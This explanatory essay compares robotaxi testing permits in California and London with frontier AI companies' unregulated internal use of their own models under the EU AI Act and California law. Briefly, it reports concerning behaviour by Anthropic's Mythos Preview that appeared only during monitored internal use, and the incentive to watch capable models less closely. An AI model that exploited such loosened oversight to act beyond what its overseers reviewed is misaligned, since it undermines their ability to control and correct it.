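# Keeping research and testing permissions from becoming unvetted deployment, in robotaxis and frontier AI

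## What a testing permission is and how use outgrows it

A testing permission lets people use a system that nobody has yet approved for ordinary service, so that they can learn how it behaves. It may be a permit from a regulator, an exemption from a safety standard, or an approval that a company gives itself. American regulators grant such permissions for robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry passengers on request. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models give themselves a similar permission when their staff start working with a new model before its release. In both fields, a test can grow until it is hard to tell from ordinary service before anyone has judged whether the system is ready for that.

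In San Francisco, people who have cleared a waitlist can use an app to summon a free ride in a small car with no steering wheel, pedals or driver's seat. Zoox, the Amazon subsidiary that builds the cars, began offering these rides in November 2025 and asked for feedback in return, to refine the service before expanding it, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025). A year later, the cars cover much of the city and run from 7 am to 2 am every day. Maxwell (2026) notes in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* that the company has given no date for opening the service to everyone.

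On February 24, 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic got access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Before giving them access, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, its first such review, because it was worried about what the model might do to the company's internal computer systems. Anthropic reports this in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes about a model. It later gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defense and decided against general release.

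Zoox needed outside permission before its cars could carry anyone, and it needs further permission before it can charge fares in California. Anthropic reviewed and approved its own model for use, as AI developers mostly do. Who grants permission is the main structural difference between the two fields, and it limits how much one field can borrow from the other.

### Why anyone permits a test

Some faults show up only in real use. In 2026 one of Zoox's cars drove into heavy smoke at an active fire, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. An employee had to guide it remotely before it could back out. Maxwell writes that the cause was software that could fail to detect heavy smoke, and that Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July. Whatever checks Zoox had run beforehand did not catch the problem, even though engineers can simulate smoke.

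Mythos Preview followed a similar course. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model passed its 24-hour review, and its most concerning behavior appeared only afterward, when staff used it under monitoring. Anthropic had worried about the model carrying out long tasks across networks, and such tasks are hard to reproduce in a short review.

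A regulator who permits a test accepts some risk to the public in return for knowledge from the test. This is reasonable only while the risk stays small. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore requires companies to test their cars under controlled conditions first, imitating the intended roads and weather as closely as practicable. Companies then use public roads to learn what the controlled tests could not show. A little evidence may be enough to permit ten cars with trained people at the wheel, because they can do only limited harm, but it is not enough for a thousand cars with nobody at the wheel.

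A test may need to grow, because rare failures take many miles to find and people soon learn little more from a test that stays at ten cars. The problem is expansion beyond scope, meaning growth past what somebody reviewed.

### Testing and deployment

Here, testing means using a system to learn about it, and deployment means using it to do real work or serve people. Legislators and agencies often draw the line elsewhere. The California DMV defines testing as driving by a manufacturer's own people "for the purpose of assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the system can do, and members of the public may ride along if nobody pays. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines deployment to cover cars that members of the public operate themselves and cars that a company sells, leases or runs for a fee outside a testing program.

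By those definitions, a free Zoox ride is a test. It also takes a passenger home at one in the morning, whatever Zoox learns from the trip. Because a ride can be both, asking a company about its purpose rarely settles whether use has gone beyond testing. It is more useful to ask whether the company would still run the trip if it had nothing left to learn from it.

### Five ways a test grows

A test can outgrow its permission in its purpose, the people exposed to it, how closely humans supervise it, the money involved and its scale.

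The purpose of a test shifts when people begin to use the system because it is useful. In June 2026 Zoox added eight restaurants and several landmarks as destinations in its San Francisco program, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*. The company learns about crowded curbs from the restaurant trips, and riders use them to get to dinner. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they came to use it "quite broadly", according to company text reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

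The group of people exposed to a test tends to widen in a set order. In Santa Monica, where Zoox started in November 2026, the first riders are employees, their families and their friends. Hall (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, reports that a waitlist for the Los Angeles area will follow in 2027, ahead of an early rider program. Employees can complain directly to the engineers, while strangers from a waitlist know only what the app shows. Pedestrians and other drivers are exposed without having signed up, and every new street adds more of them. With an AI model, exposure spreads from the developer's staff to its partners and customers, and it includes anyone whose data or computers the model can reach.

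Supervision loosens visibly in a car when the safety driver (a trained person who can take over the driving) leaves the seat, but the change is harder to see with AI models. Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more tools and access than earlier models, and checked in with it less often. The company's general explanation, which appears in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, is that people can usually get more done by giving a capable model more freedom, so they have "a natural incentive" to watch it less closely. A test that goes well thus leads people to reduce the supervision that made the test acceptable.

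Money is the easiest of the five to spot, at least with taxis, because a company either charges a fare or does not. Zoox now charges in Las Vegas, where it used to carry the public for free. When an AI company uses its own model internally, no customer pays, so an inspector looking for a transaction would find none. The company still has a financial stake in that use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) traces the stake to research, where the model can take over the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest and most valuable labor.

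Scale means more cars, longer hours and a larger area, or more copies of a model working on more tasks. Zoox's program is still small for the industry, with about 100 vehicles in September 2026 against nearly 4,000 at Alphabet's Waymo. But rarer failures start to matter as a program grows. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 trips, but it should appear about ten times in a million.

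### Five small extensions

Suppose a regulator lets an invented company, Tern, run ten cars on weekdays. A safety driver sits in each car. The riders are Tern's staff, and they travel fixed routes so that engineers can study left turns across traffic. Each car makes ten trips a day, so the fleet makes 500 a week. Every three months Tern asks for one change.

| Month | What Tern asks for | The reason it gives |
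|---|---|---|
| 3 | Admit 300 volunteers from a waitlist | Staff know the cars too well to behave like ordinary riders |
| 6 | Let riders choose where they go | The fixed routes have stopped turning up anything new |
| 9 | Take out the safety drivers and have remote staff watch the cars | No driver has had to step in for eight weeks |
| 12 | Charge $3 a ride | People book free rides and fail to appear, which spoils the data |
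| 15 | Run 20 cars, seven days a week | Rare faults take more miles to find |

All five reasons are honest, and an official could defend granting each request. By month 15, members of the public are paying for 1,400 trips a week in driverless cars, to destinations they choose. This is a taxi service, but the regulator has no record of deciding to start one. At each step, the official compared the request with the previous quarter's arrangement and found the difference modest. Nobody went back to the original safety review, which had assumed trained drivers and staff passengers.

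The changes also compound. Tern cited eight quiet weeks to justify removing the drivers. At 500 trips a week, that is 4,000 trips, which the enlarged fleet makes in under three weeks. A fault too rare to have shown up in the first 4,000 trips could show up in the next 4,000, with no driver to catch it.

California would stop Tern at two of these steps. Driving without a safety driver requires a separate testing permit, and a company may not charge the public for rides in a test car.

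### Which agency controls what

The DMV is one of three agencies with authority over robotaxis in California. It decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads and under what conditions, and it issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Since April 2026 it has also been able to restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather its cars drive in, when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into work zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

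The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. In 2018 it opened pilot programs, which offer only free rides, and in 2020 it added deployment programs, in which companies may charge passengers. A company needs the matching DMV permit before it can enter either type of program, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for the vehicle itself and can waive them. Waymo adapts ordinary cars that still have a steering wheel and brake pedal, while Zoox's vehicle has neither and needed an exemption. In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads but not charge fares. In July 2026 it allowed paid service, with up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides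 in Las Vegas* (2026). This federal permission did not let Zoox charge in San Francisco. As of September Zoox had applied to the DMV for a deployment permit and was not on the CPUC's list of companies that may offer paid rides.

California cities have no permitting power over automated driving, as San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA) pointed out in a 2023 fact sheet, *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California*. At the time, the large majority of the state's automated miles were driven on San Francisco's streets.

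State permits apply only to cars that drive themselves. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. At Level 2, usually called driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. From Level 3 up, the automation does all the driving, though a Level 3 car can still require a person to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive itself. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. California requires permits for Levels 3 to 5.

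The California DMV classifies a car by what its system can do, or what its makers designed it to do, regardless of whether someone is on board to monitor it. A robotaxi with a safety driver therefore does not count as driver assistance. This rule gives companies an incentive to describe their cars as Level 2.

### Frontier models and who permits their use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Internal deployment is the use of such a model for real work inside the company that developed it, though legal definitions vary. Stix and colleagues define it more broadly as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, which would include pure testing. A research preview is a model or product that a developer releases to outsiders as unfinished or experimental, and the developer decides whether to call it that.

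Stix and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2025 and concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Governments have acted since then, but most of their measures stop short of requiring a permit. A presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day window for developers to show models to national security agencies before launch. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized a testing framework in August, also voluntary, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's survey *Regulating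 the Frontier* (2026).

Outside testers examine models, including Mythos Preview, but largely on the developer's terms. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let outside groups assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

The federal government can still act abruptly. In June 2026 an export control directive from the Department of Commerce led Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for about three weeks, according to the article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But the directive interrupted the release of models already on the market. It was not a permit that a company must hold before its own staff can start work.

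The gap matters more as developers hold more back. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A model under that policy would never launch publicly, which is when most outside review now takes place. It could do real work for years with only its developer's approval. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

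## Deciding whether a robotaxi service counts as testing

A company can avoid California's autonomous-vehicle permits by saying its cars are only Level 2. An official has to decide whether that claim is true first, because caps on fleet size, bans on fares and reporting duties apply only to companies that need a permit. The company usually knows far more about the car than the official.

A company can also make the claim honestly. A self-driving car with a safety driver can look identical from the pavement to an ordinary car with good driver assistance, because in both the software steers and brakes while a person watches the road with their hands near the wheel. Regulators in California and London have faced services of this kind three times in ten years and treated them differently.

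### Uber in San Francisco, 2016

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. The DMV wrote to Uber that day to say the cars needed one, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Uber replied that they didn't need a permit because a driver was still present, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Uber has Removed its Self-driving Cars from San Franciscos Roads* (2016). In a statement reported by MacRumors (2016), Uber also complained of uneven treatment, saying that its cars could do no more than a Tesla with Autopilot and that Tesla's customers used Autopilot without a permit.

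The wording of California's vehicle code gave Uber some basis for arguing that its cars were not autonomous. The code does not count a car as autonomous if its systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", and Uber's cars plainly needed monitoring. ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016) reports that drivers had instructions to take the wheel for right turns across bike lanes, because engineers were still working on a fault in how the cars made those turns.

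If needing supervision exempted a car, as Uber argued, hardly any prototype would need a testing permit, since prototypes need supervision until the tests succeed. A car could avoid review because of a defect, such as handling bike lanes badly. The DMV's permit for testing with a driver would have covered nothing, yet 20 other companies had obtained one. Uber's comparison with Autopilot was fair about what the cars could do that month, but it ignored their purpose. Tesla sold Autopilot to help a driver, while Uber was developing a car that wouldn't need one.

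The DMV demanded for a week that Uber stop, then revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. It said it had issued the registrations improperly because nobody had marked the cars as test vehicles, Thanawala (2016) reports in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*. This narrow ground let the DMV avoid a long argument about what "autonomous" means, since an unregistered car may not use the road whatever software it runs. The department also invited Uber to apply for a permit, according to CapRadio's *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (2016).

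The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out in *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration* that the permit cost $150, so the fee cannot explain Uber's refusal to apply. A likelier reason is that applying would have meant accepting that a supervised car could be autonomous, and the DMV's testing rules would then have applied to everything Uber did next.

California enforced its testing rules, but only after Uber had carried passengers for a week. The decision applied only within the state, and Uber moved its test to Arizona. In 2018, one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe with a safety driver at the wheel.

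### Tesla in the Bay Area

Tesla has run a larger service in California for longer, and the state has let it continue. Tesla holds two relevant permits, but neither covers a robotaxi.

In March 2025, the California DMV (2025) listed Tesla among 30 companies that could test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver. Tesla was not among the six that could test without one or the three that could deploy.

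The other is a charter-party carrier permit from the CPUC, which companies use to run limousines and charter buses. Tesla applied for it in November 2024 and received it in March 2025. It then planned to drive its own employees on prearranged trips, according to Dnistran (2025), *Tesla Gets Ride-Hailing Permit In California, But It's Not What You Think*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla makes step toward robotaxi services in California. What to know*, a company needs this permit before it can join the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programs, but the permit alone doesn't allow autonomous rides, even with someone behind the wheel.

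Tesla started its ride service in July 2025, and officials objected at once. The CPUC said that Tesla had no approval to carry customers in autonomous vehicles, "paid or unpaid, with or without a driver", and had not asked for any. The DMV said that Tesla's testing permit did not cover commercial passenger service. State senator Scott Wiener said the state should impound the cars if Tesla deployed autonomous vehicles without permits. San Jose Inside's *Tesla's Bay Area Employees-only 'Robotaxi' Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver* reports all three statements.

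Although these three statements sound like a ban, Tesla could run its service because they concerned autonomous vehicles, and its cars are not legally autonomous. In October, Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that it had completed more than 40,000 rides, almost all of which had used its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software at some point.

Tesla classes its software as Level 2, so the person in the front seat is driving and the software is a tool, much like cruise control. Such a car is ineligible for a DMV autonomous-vehicle permit, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules*, and therefore for the CPUC's autonomous programs. The CPUC does not prohibit chauffeurs from using driver assistance or regulate how they use it.

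Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, applied this reasoning to Tesla in a podcast interview in March 2026. Tsen said the person at the wheel "is not a safety driver." Tsen compared the service to someone using Tesla's software while driving for Uber, according to Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'*. Tsen also understood that Tesla had no DMV permit, which conflicts with the DMV's own list from a year earlier.

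So the same car, with the same employee in the same seat, can fall under two very different sets of rules.

| | As a test of an autonomous vehicle | As a Level 2 car with a chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Safety driver | Ordinary driver, responsible throughout |
| Permits | DMV testing permit, CPUC charter-party permit and CPUC pilot permit | CPUC charter-party permit |
| Fares from the public | Forbidden | Allowed |
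| Regular data for the CPUC | Every quarter | None |
| Crash reports | Any collision, within a day, to the CPUC and NHTSA | Mainly serious crashes, to NHTSA |

### What the public learns about each service

Waymo and Zoox file quarterly reports with the CPUC, which publishes them, because they take part in its autonomous programs. Tesla doesn't file these reports. The CPUC has asked companies in its deployment program, such as Waymo, for more detail than those in its pilot program, such as Zoox, which reported totals rather than individual trips. In 2024 it added reports on individual incidents, including traffic citations and "stoppage events", according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. A stoppage event occurs when a car gets stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help.

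Charter-party carriers have to follow state rules on insurance, inspections, and drug and alcohol testing, and Tesla must report certain crashes to NHTSA, so Electrek goes too far in describing this as "no oversight". By October 2025 Tesla had reported three crashes, none of which it blamed on its software. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind as the Tesla slowed down.

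A regulator can learn little about Tesla's software from its record of three crash reports in 40,000 rides. The record is reassuring for passengers, but an alert driver who keeps taking over can prevent crashes even when the system is poor. Anyone deciding whether Tesla could remove its drivers would need to know how often they step in, which the crash reports do not include.

Tesla has told the CPUC that special limits on carriers using Level 2 systems would treat identical cars differently, because any Californian may use such a system, and so may any Uber or Lyft driver. Tesla trains and audits its drivers and tells customers when they sign up that the ride will use Level 2 software, and it would accept rules requiring other carriers to do the same. It opposes Waymo's proposal to make Level 2 carriers file the quarterly reports. In its November reply, Tesla (2025) said this would give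 the CPUC "voluminous data of little value" and could discourage carriers from using technology that saves lives. It added that the CPUC could still ask for data on a particular trip.

The point about equal treatment is a good one where a Lyft driver happens to own a car with driver assistance, but it is weaker for a company that owns the whole fleet, writes the software, employs the drivers and uses the software on nearly every ride. Tesla's crash figures also do not show how much its software contributes to safety. Tesla counted one crash for every 6.36 million miles with its driver-assistance software on, compared with one for every 702,000 miles in the country as a whole. But the first figure covers a supervising driver and the software together, in Teslas, on whatever roads people choose to use it, while the national figure covers every kind of car on every kind of road.

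A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 also supports Tesla's case. Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections because requests for remote help came in faster than Waymo's staff could answer them. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its own cars had completed every ride that day. Tesla's cars had a driver in the seat, which is a real safeguard, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of drivers than for the quality of Tesla's software.

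The question was still open in late 2026. On August 28, 2025, the CPUC began a rulemaking that includes Level 2 cars, and asked companies about driver training, passenger consent, insurance and possible new risks. A year later, the draft of the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) dealt with matters such as airports, new vehicle types and suspended permits, but it contained no rules for Level 2 cars and kept the proceeding open. In December the commissioners voted 5–0 to let robotaxis serve airports (Hale, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, 2026).

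The airport vote made little difference to Tesla, because the old restriction had applied only to driverless cars in the pilot program. Tesla had been taking passengers to and from San José's airport since October 2025 on its charter-party permit, and it was still on none of the CPUC's lists of autonomous carriers, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese portal Sina Finance.

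### London's unused permit

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, knew about the self-driving software when it licensed the cars as private-hire vehicles, the ordinary category for cars that people book in advance. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

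Since May 15, companies had also been able to apply to a national agency, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for a permit to carry passengers in automated vehicles with or without a safety driver. No operator had completed even the first stage of that process in London when the rides began, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

There is a good case that Uber and Wayve took the cautious course. The new scheme was less than four months old, and nobody knew how long an application would take. Under private-hire law, every car had a trained person in it, and it was clear who would be responsible for a crash. A company that is unsure of its software should keep a driver, and regulators should not make that harder than going driverless.

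Uber and Wayve arguably avoided the review that Parliament had designed for their service. The new scheme's permit also covers cars with safety drivers, so they could have kept their drivers and still gone through that review. Instead, they chose a type of licence that establishes who is responsible for the trip and was never meant to assess driving software. They also charged fares from the first day, and Wayve called the service the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, although the cars' licences depend on somebody driving them.

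On balance, the companies seem to have been cautious on the road and to have chosen the licensing route that was convenient for them. Nobody was misled about who was responsible, and the companies did not defy a regulator as Uber had in 2016. The harder decision will come when they ask to remove the drivers. They will then be able to cite months of paid trips, but officials will have to decide whether trips made outside the driverless scheme count as evidence under it. Transport for London could make that evidence more useful by collecting records now of when and why drivers take over.

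### Three tests for classifying a car

A regulator can classify a service by what the system was designed to do, by what it does on the trip, or by how the company advertises it. The three services looked much the same on the road, with software driving and a person watching. The companies also described them in similar terms: Uber spoke of self-driving cars, Tesla of a "Robotaxi" and Wayve of autonomous rides. California nonetheless treated Uber and Tesla differently because of what it understood each company to be building. By the same standard, it would probably have required a testing permit for Wayve's cars.

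Officials can apply California's design-based approach before the first trip, which is a large practical advantage. It also covers prototypes that do not work yet, which Uber's argument would have exempted.

The weakness of judging a system by its design is that the company holds the evidence. A developer can keep requiring supervision in the manual while it improves the software toward the point where the car hardly needs it. An update can also make an accurate label out of date overnight. An official should therefore also ask whether engineers run the same software without a driver anywhere else, and whether the company has told investors or another regulator that it plans to remove the driver. In its February filing, Tesla called its cars in California Level 2 and its service in Austin, Texas, autonomous. The two fleets may run different software, but an official would want Tesla to document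 any difference.

An official can judge a service by what happens on the trip, using logs to check how many miles the software drove, how often the driver took over, and what would have happened if the driver hadn't. This approach comes closest to measuring the actual risk, and it would identify a Level 2 service that had become self-driving in practice.

But companies adjust to whatever threshold a regulator chooses. Suppose Tern, the invented company from the previous section, learns that it needs a permit once its software drives more than 90 percent of the miles. It tells its drivers to steer the last few streets of every ride. The software's share drops to 85 percent, but the hard intersections in the middle of the trip are as risky as before. An accurate figure can also mislead. Tesla stated that almost every ride used its software "at some point," which would be true whether the software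 drove one block of each ride or the entire way.

California gets regular trip data only from companies it has already classified as autonomous, so it lacks the evidence it would need to reclassify any others under this test. A test based on conduct alone would also cover a Lyft driver who switches on driver assistance in a private car, though few people would call that a robotaxi trial.

A company's advertising is easy to check, and it affects safety directly, because a passenger who believes the car drives itself may not worry when the driver looks away. Waymo has asked the CPUC to stop Level 2 carriers from using the words "driverless", "self-driving" and "robotaxi". Uber, which argued in 2016 that its supervised cars needed no permit, asked in 2025 for rules on how such carriers describe their cars. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Waymo competes with Tesla and Uber sells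 rides in other companies' robotaxis.

In its reply, Tesla argued only that a further rule would be redundant because California already bans misleading advertising, though Electrek took this as a demand for the right to call the service driverless. The DMV has used the existing law, but it is a slow remedy. In the summer of 2025, the department was in administrative court seeking to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for at least 30 days over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which Tesla had already been using to sell cars for years.

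Companies can easily game a test based on advertising. A company can advertise a robotaxi while its terms of service, which customers accept once and forget, describe a Level 2 car with a driver. A more careful company can call a self-driving prototype a premium chauffeur service and attract no attention. Changing the description also doesn't change the car. A bold advertisement is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, but the outcome should depend on other evidence.

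Design is the best of the three criteria for deciding who needs a permit, and logs and advertisements can serve as evidence that a company has described its design wrongly. But too much still depends on that one decision. In California, classifying a system as Level 2 removes the permit requirement, the limit on fares and the regular reports, so the label is very valuable to a company and a mistake can seriously harm the public.

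The CPUC could make the testing question matter less by requiring reports regardless of which permit a carrier holds. It could collect basic trip data from any carrier that runs its own fleet and uses driving software on most of its rides, whatever level of automation the company claims. A Lyft driver with a private car would be exempt. Tesla could keep its permit, its fares and its drivers, but it would have to report how often those drivers take over from the software. Tesla has objected that such reports would confuse two different technologies and exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. The objection about authority may be right if the CPUC acts under its autonomous-vehicle program, but it is weaker against a rule for charter-party carriers in general, because the CPUC already supervises those carriers and can inspect their records.

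## Deciding whether internal or research use of an AI model counts as deployment

California classifies cars by what their makers designed them to do. This works poorly for a frontier model, because its developer designs it for almost any kind of office work and can test it and use it for programming on the same day. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace much of the difficulty to an assumption legislators took from product regulation, that a company develops a product first and uses it afterward.

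Suppose a fictional developer, Dunlin, finishes training a model in January 2027. Dunlin has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, and revenue of several billion dollars a year. That month, ten researchers in San Francisco and New York run safety tests on the model, and nobody else uses it. In February, some engineers ask to use it to fix bugs, which would also show how well it works on a real codebase. By April, the model writes most of the training code for its successor, and engineers in all three offices depend on it. No customer has ever used it, and nobody at Dunlin can say what day testing ended.

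### The EU AI Act and a company's own use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies when a provider, usually the developer, places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The definition doesn't require a customer, so on its plain wording, Dunlin put a system into service when its Dublin engineers started working with the model.

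That alone would impose few duties on Dunlin. The Act regulates a system (a model plus the software, tools and permissions around it) separately from the model inside it. Its heaviest duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses, which do not include writing training code. The duties relevant here fall on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers such models only when a provider places them on the market.

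Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the law's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses this as its main argument that the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models. A model can do little inside a company until engineers connect it to code, computers and data, and connecting it makes it part of a system. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research and co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal tools built on weaker models but exempt those built on the strongest.

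Pistillo also finds ways the Act could apply that do not depend on "putting into service". A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes, so Dunlin's Dublin office could qualify as one. Even if the model ran only in California, the Act could apply because staff in Dublin use the code it produces. Pistillo is less sure of the argument that internal use amounts to "placing on the market", because it stretches the phrase beyond its ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between that trigger and the Act's other main one, "putting into service".

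This argument may not settle the matter, because Recital 97 also contains an exception for a provider's own model when the provider uses it in "purely internal processes". The exception applies only if those processes are not essential to offering anything to third parties and the use does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not test the argument against it, as Dunlin's lawyers certainly would. If Dunlin means to sell the successor, code that trains it looks essential to a product, which would rule out the exception. If Dunlin plans to keep the successor in-house as well, its lawyers can argue that nothing ever reaches a third party. The exception would then help developers most when they keep their strongest models in-house.

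The argument also relies heavily on Recital 97. Pistillo notes elsewhere in the memorandum that under EU case law a recital cannot override an article, and uses this against a broad reading of Recital 109, which appears to excuse scientific users of models. The same objection could apply to Recital 97, because Article 2(1)(a) lists only "placing on the market" as a trigger for models, while for systems it also lists "putting into service". A court could reasonably answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but no court has done so, and Pistillo calls the whole question open.

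The term "intended purpose" causes a smaller difficulty. The Act defines it by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an in-house tool may have none of these. Pistillo replies that if a provider meant to use a system internally, internal use is its purpose. This seems right, but an official would have to prove the provider's intention from emails and meeting notes.

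### Research that the AI Act leaves out

Dunlin could instead argue that its model is still a research project. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before anyone places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. This clearly covers Dunlin's January tests. The exclusion ends the moment service begins, so if Dunlin's own use counts as service, it does not cover April. February is harder to classify because Dunlin's engineers took up the model gradually. Fixing real bugs that month was arguably the first use of the system, but it was also how Dunlin learned whether the model was any good.

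The exclusion in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act is permanent, but it covers a system or model only if scientific research is the "sole purpose" for which it was built and put into use. A general-purpose model that also drafts emails and fixes bugs has more than one purpose. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system enters service.

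The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats research as scientific when people do it under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and as product-oriented when the aim is to develop a product or scale up production. In AI, scientific research would include deliberately training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. Making better use of the chips that train commercial models would be product-oriented, and so, clearly, would training code for Dunlin's next model.

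Pistillo sets out limits to the comparison. Size is a poor guide to whether research is scientific, since a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider can still be scientific. A project's purpose can also change. A model might discover a new learning method in a purely scientific project, and the developer might then build its next product on that method. Developers can easily claim an exemption that depends on purpose, and such claims are hard to disprove, though the word "sole" makes the exemption much harder to claim for a model that half the company uses.

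### Article 60 and testing in real-world conditions

The AI Act contains something close to a road-testing permit. Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before the system meets the Act's full requirements. The test does not count as putting the system into service as long as the provider keeps to the conditions. The provider must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules and can carry out unannounced inspections. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, much as a safety driver does, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test may last six months and can be extended once for six more.

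Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow this. To extend the test, the provider only has to notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs more time. An overworked authority could therefore let a test start and run for a year without making a decision. But the test still has to end, so a company like Tern couldn't have kept adding one small change every quarter indefinitely.

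The EU amended Article 60 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package that entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 60 had covered only the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. It now also covers high-risk AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, according to recital 26 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The wider rules have applied since August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the time limits, the 30-day rule, the research exclusions or the definition of putting into service.

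A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a separate group of products, including motor vehicles, if they first adopt a framework for the tests. Most of Article 60's safeguards still apply, including the time limit and informed consent, but the system's decisions don't have to be reversible. That exception makes sense for cars because a collision can't be undone. However, consent covers people who participate in a test, and it isn't clear that a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has agreed to take part.

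For now companies have limited reason to use these routes, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Testing approvals are available for high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Dunlin neither needs an approval nor can get one, because its coding model is not a high-risk system under the Act, even though the model builds its own successor.

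### California and the meaning of "deploy"

Under California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, a company's internal use of its own frontier model does not count as deployment. The law defines deploying a model as giving a third party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Dunlin could therefore send its model to an outside safety tester without deploying it. If it gave the model to a bank that wanted to find holes in its own software, it would probably be deploying it, even if the bank sent back useful reports. Cases between these two are open to argument because the exclusion depends on which purpose is "primary".

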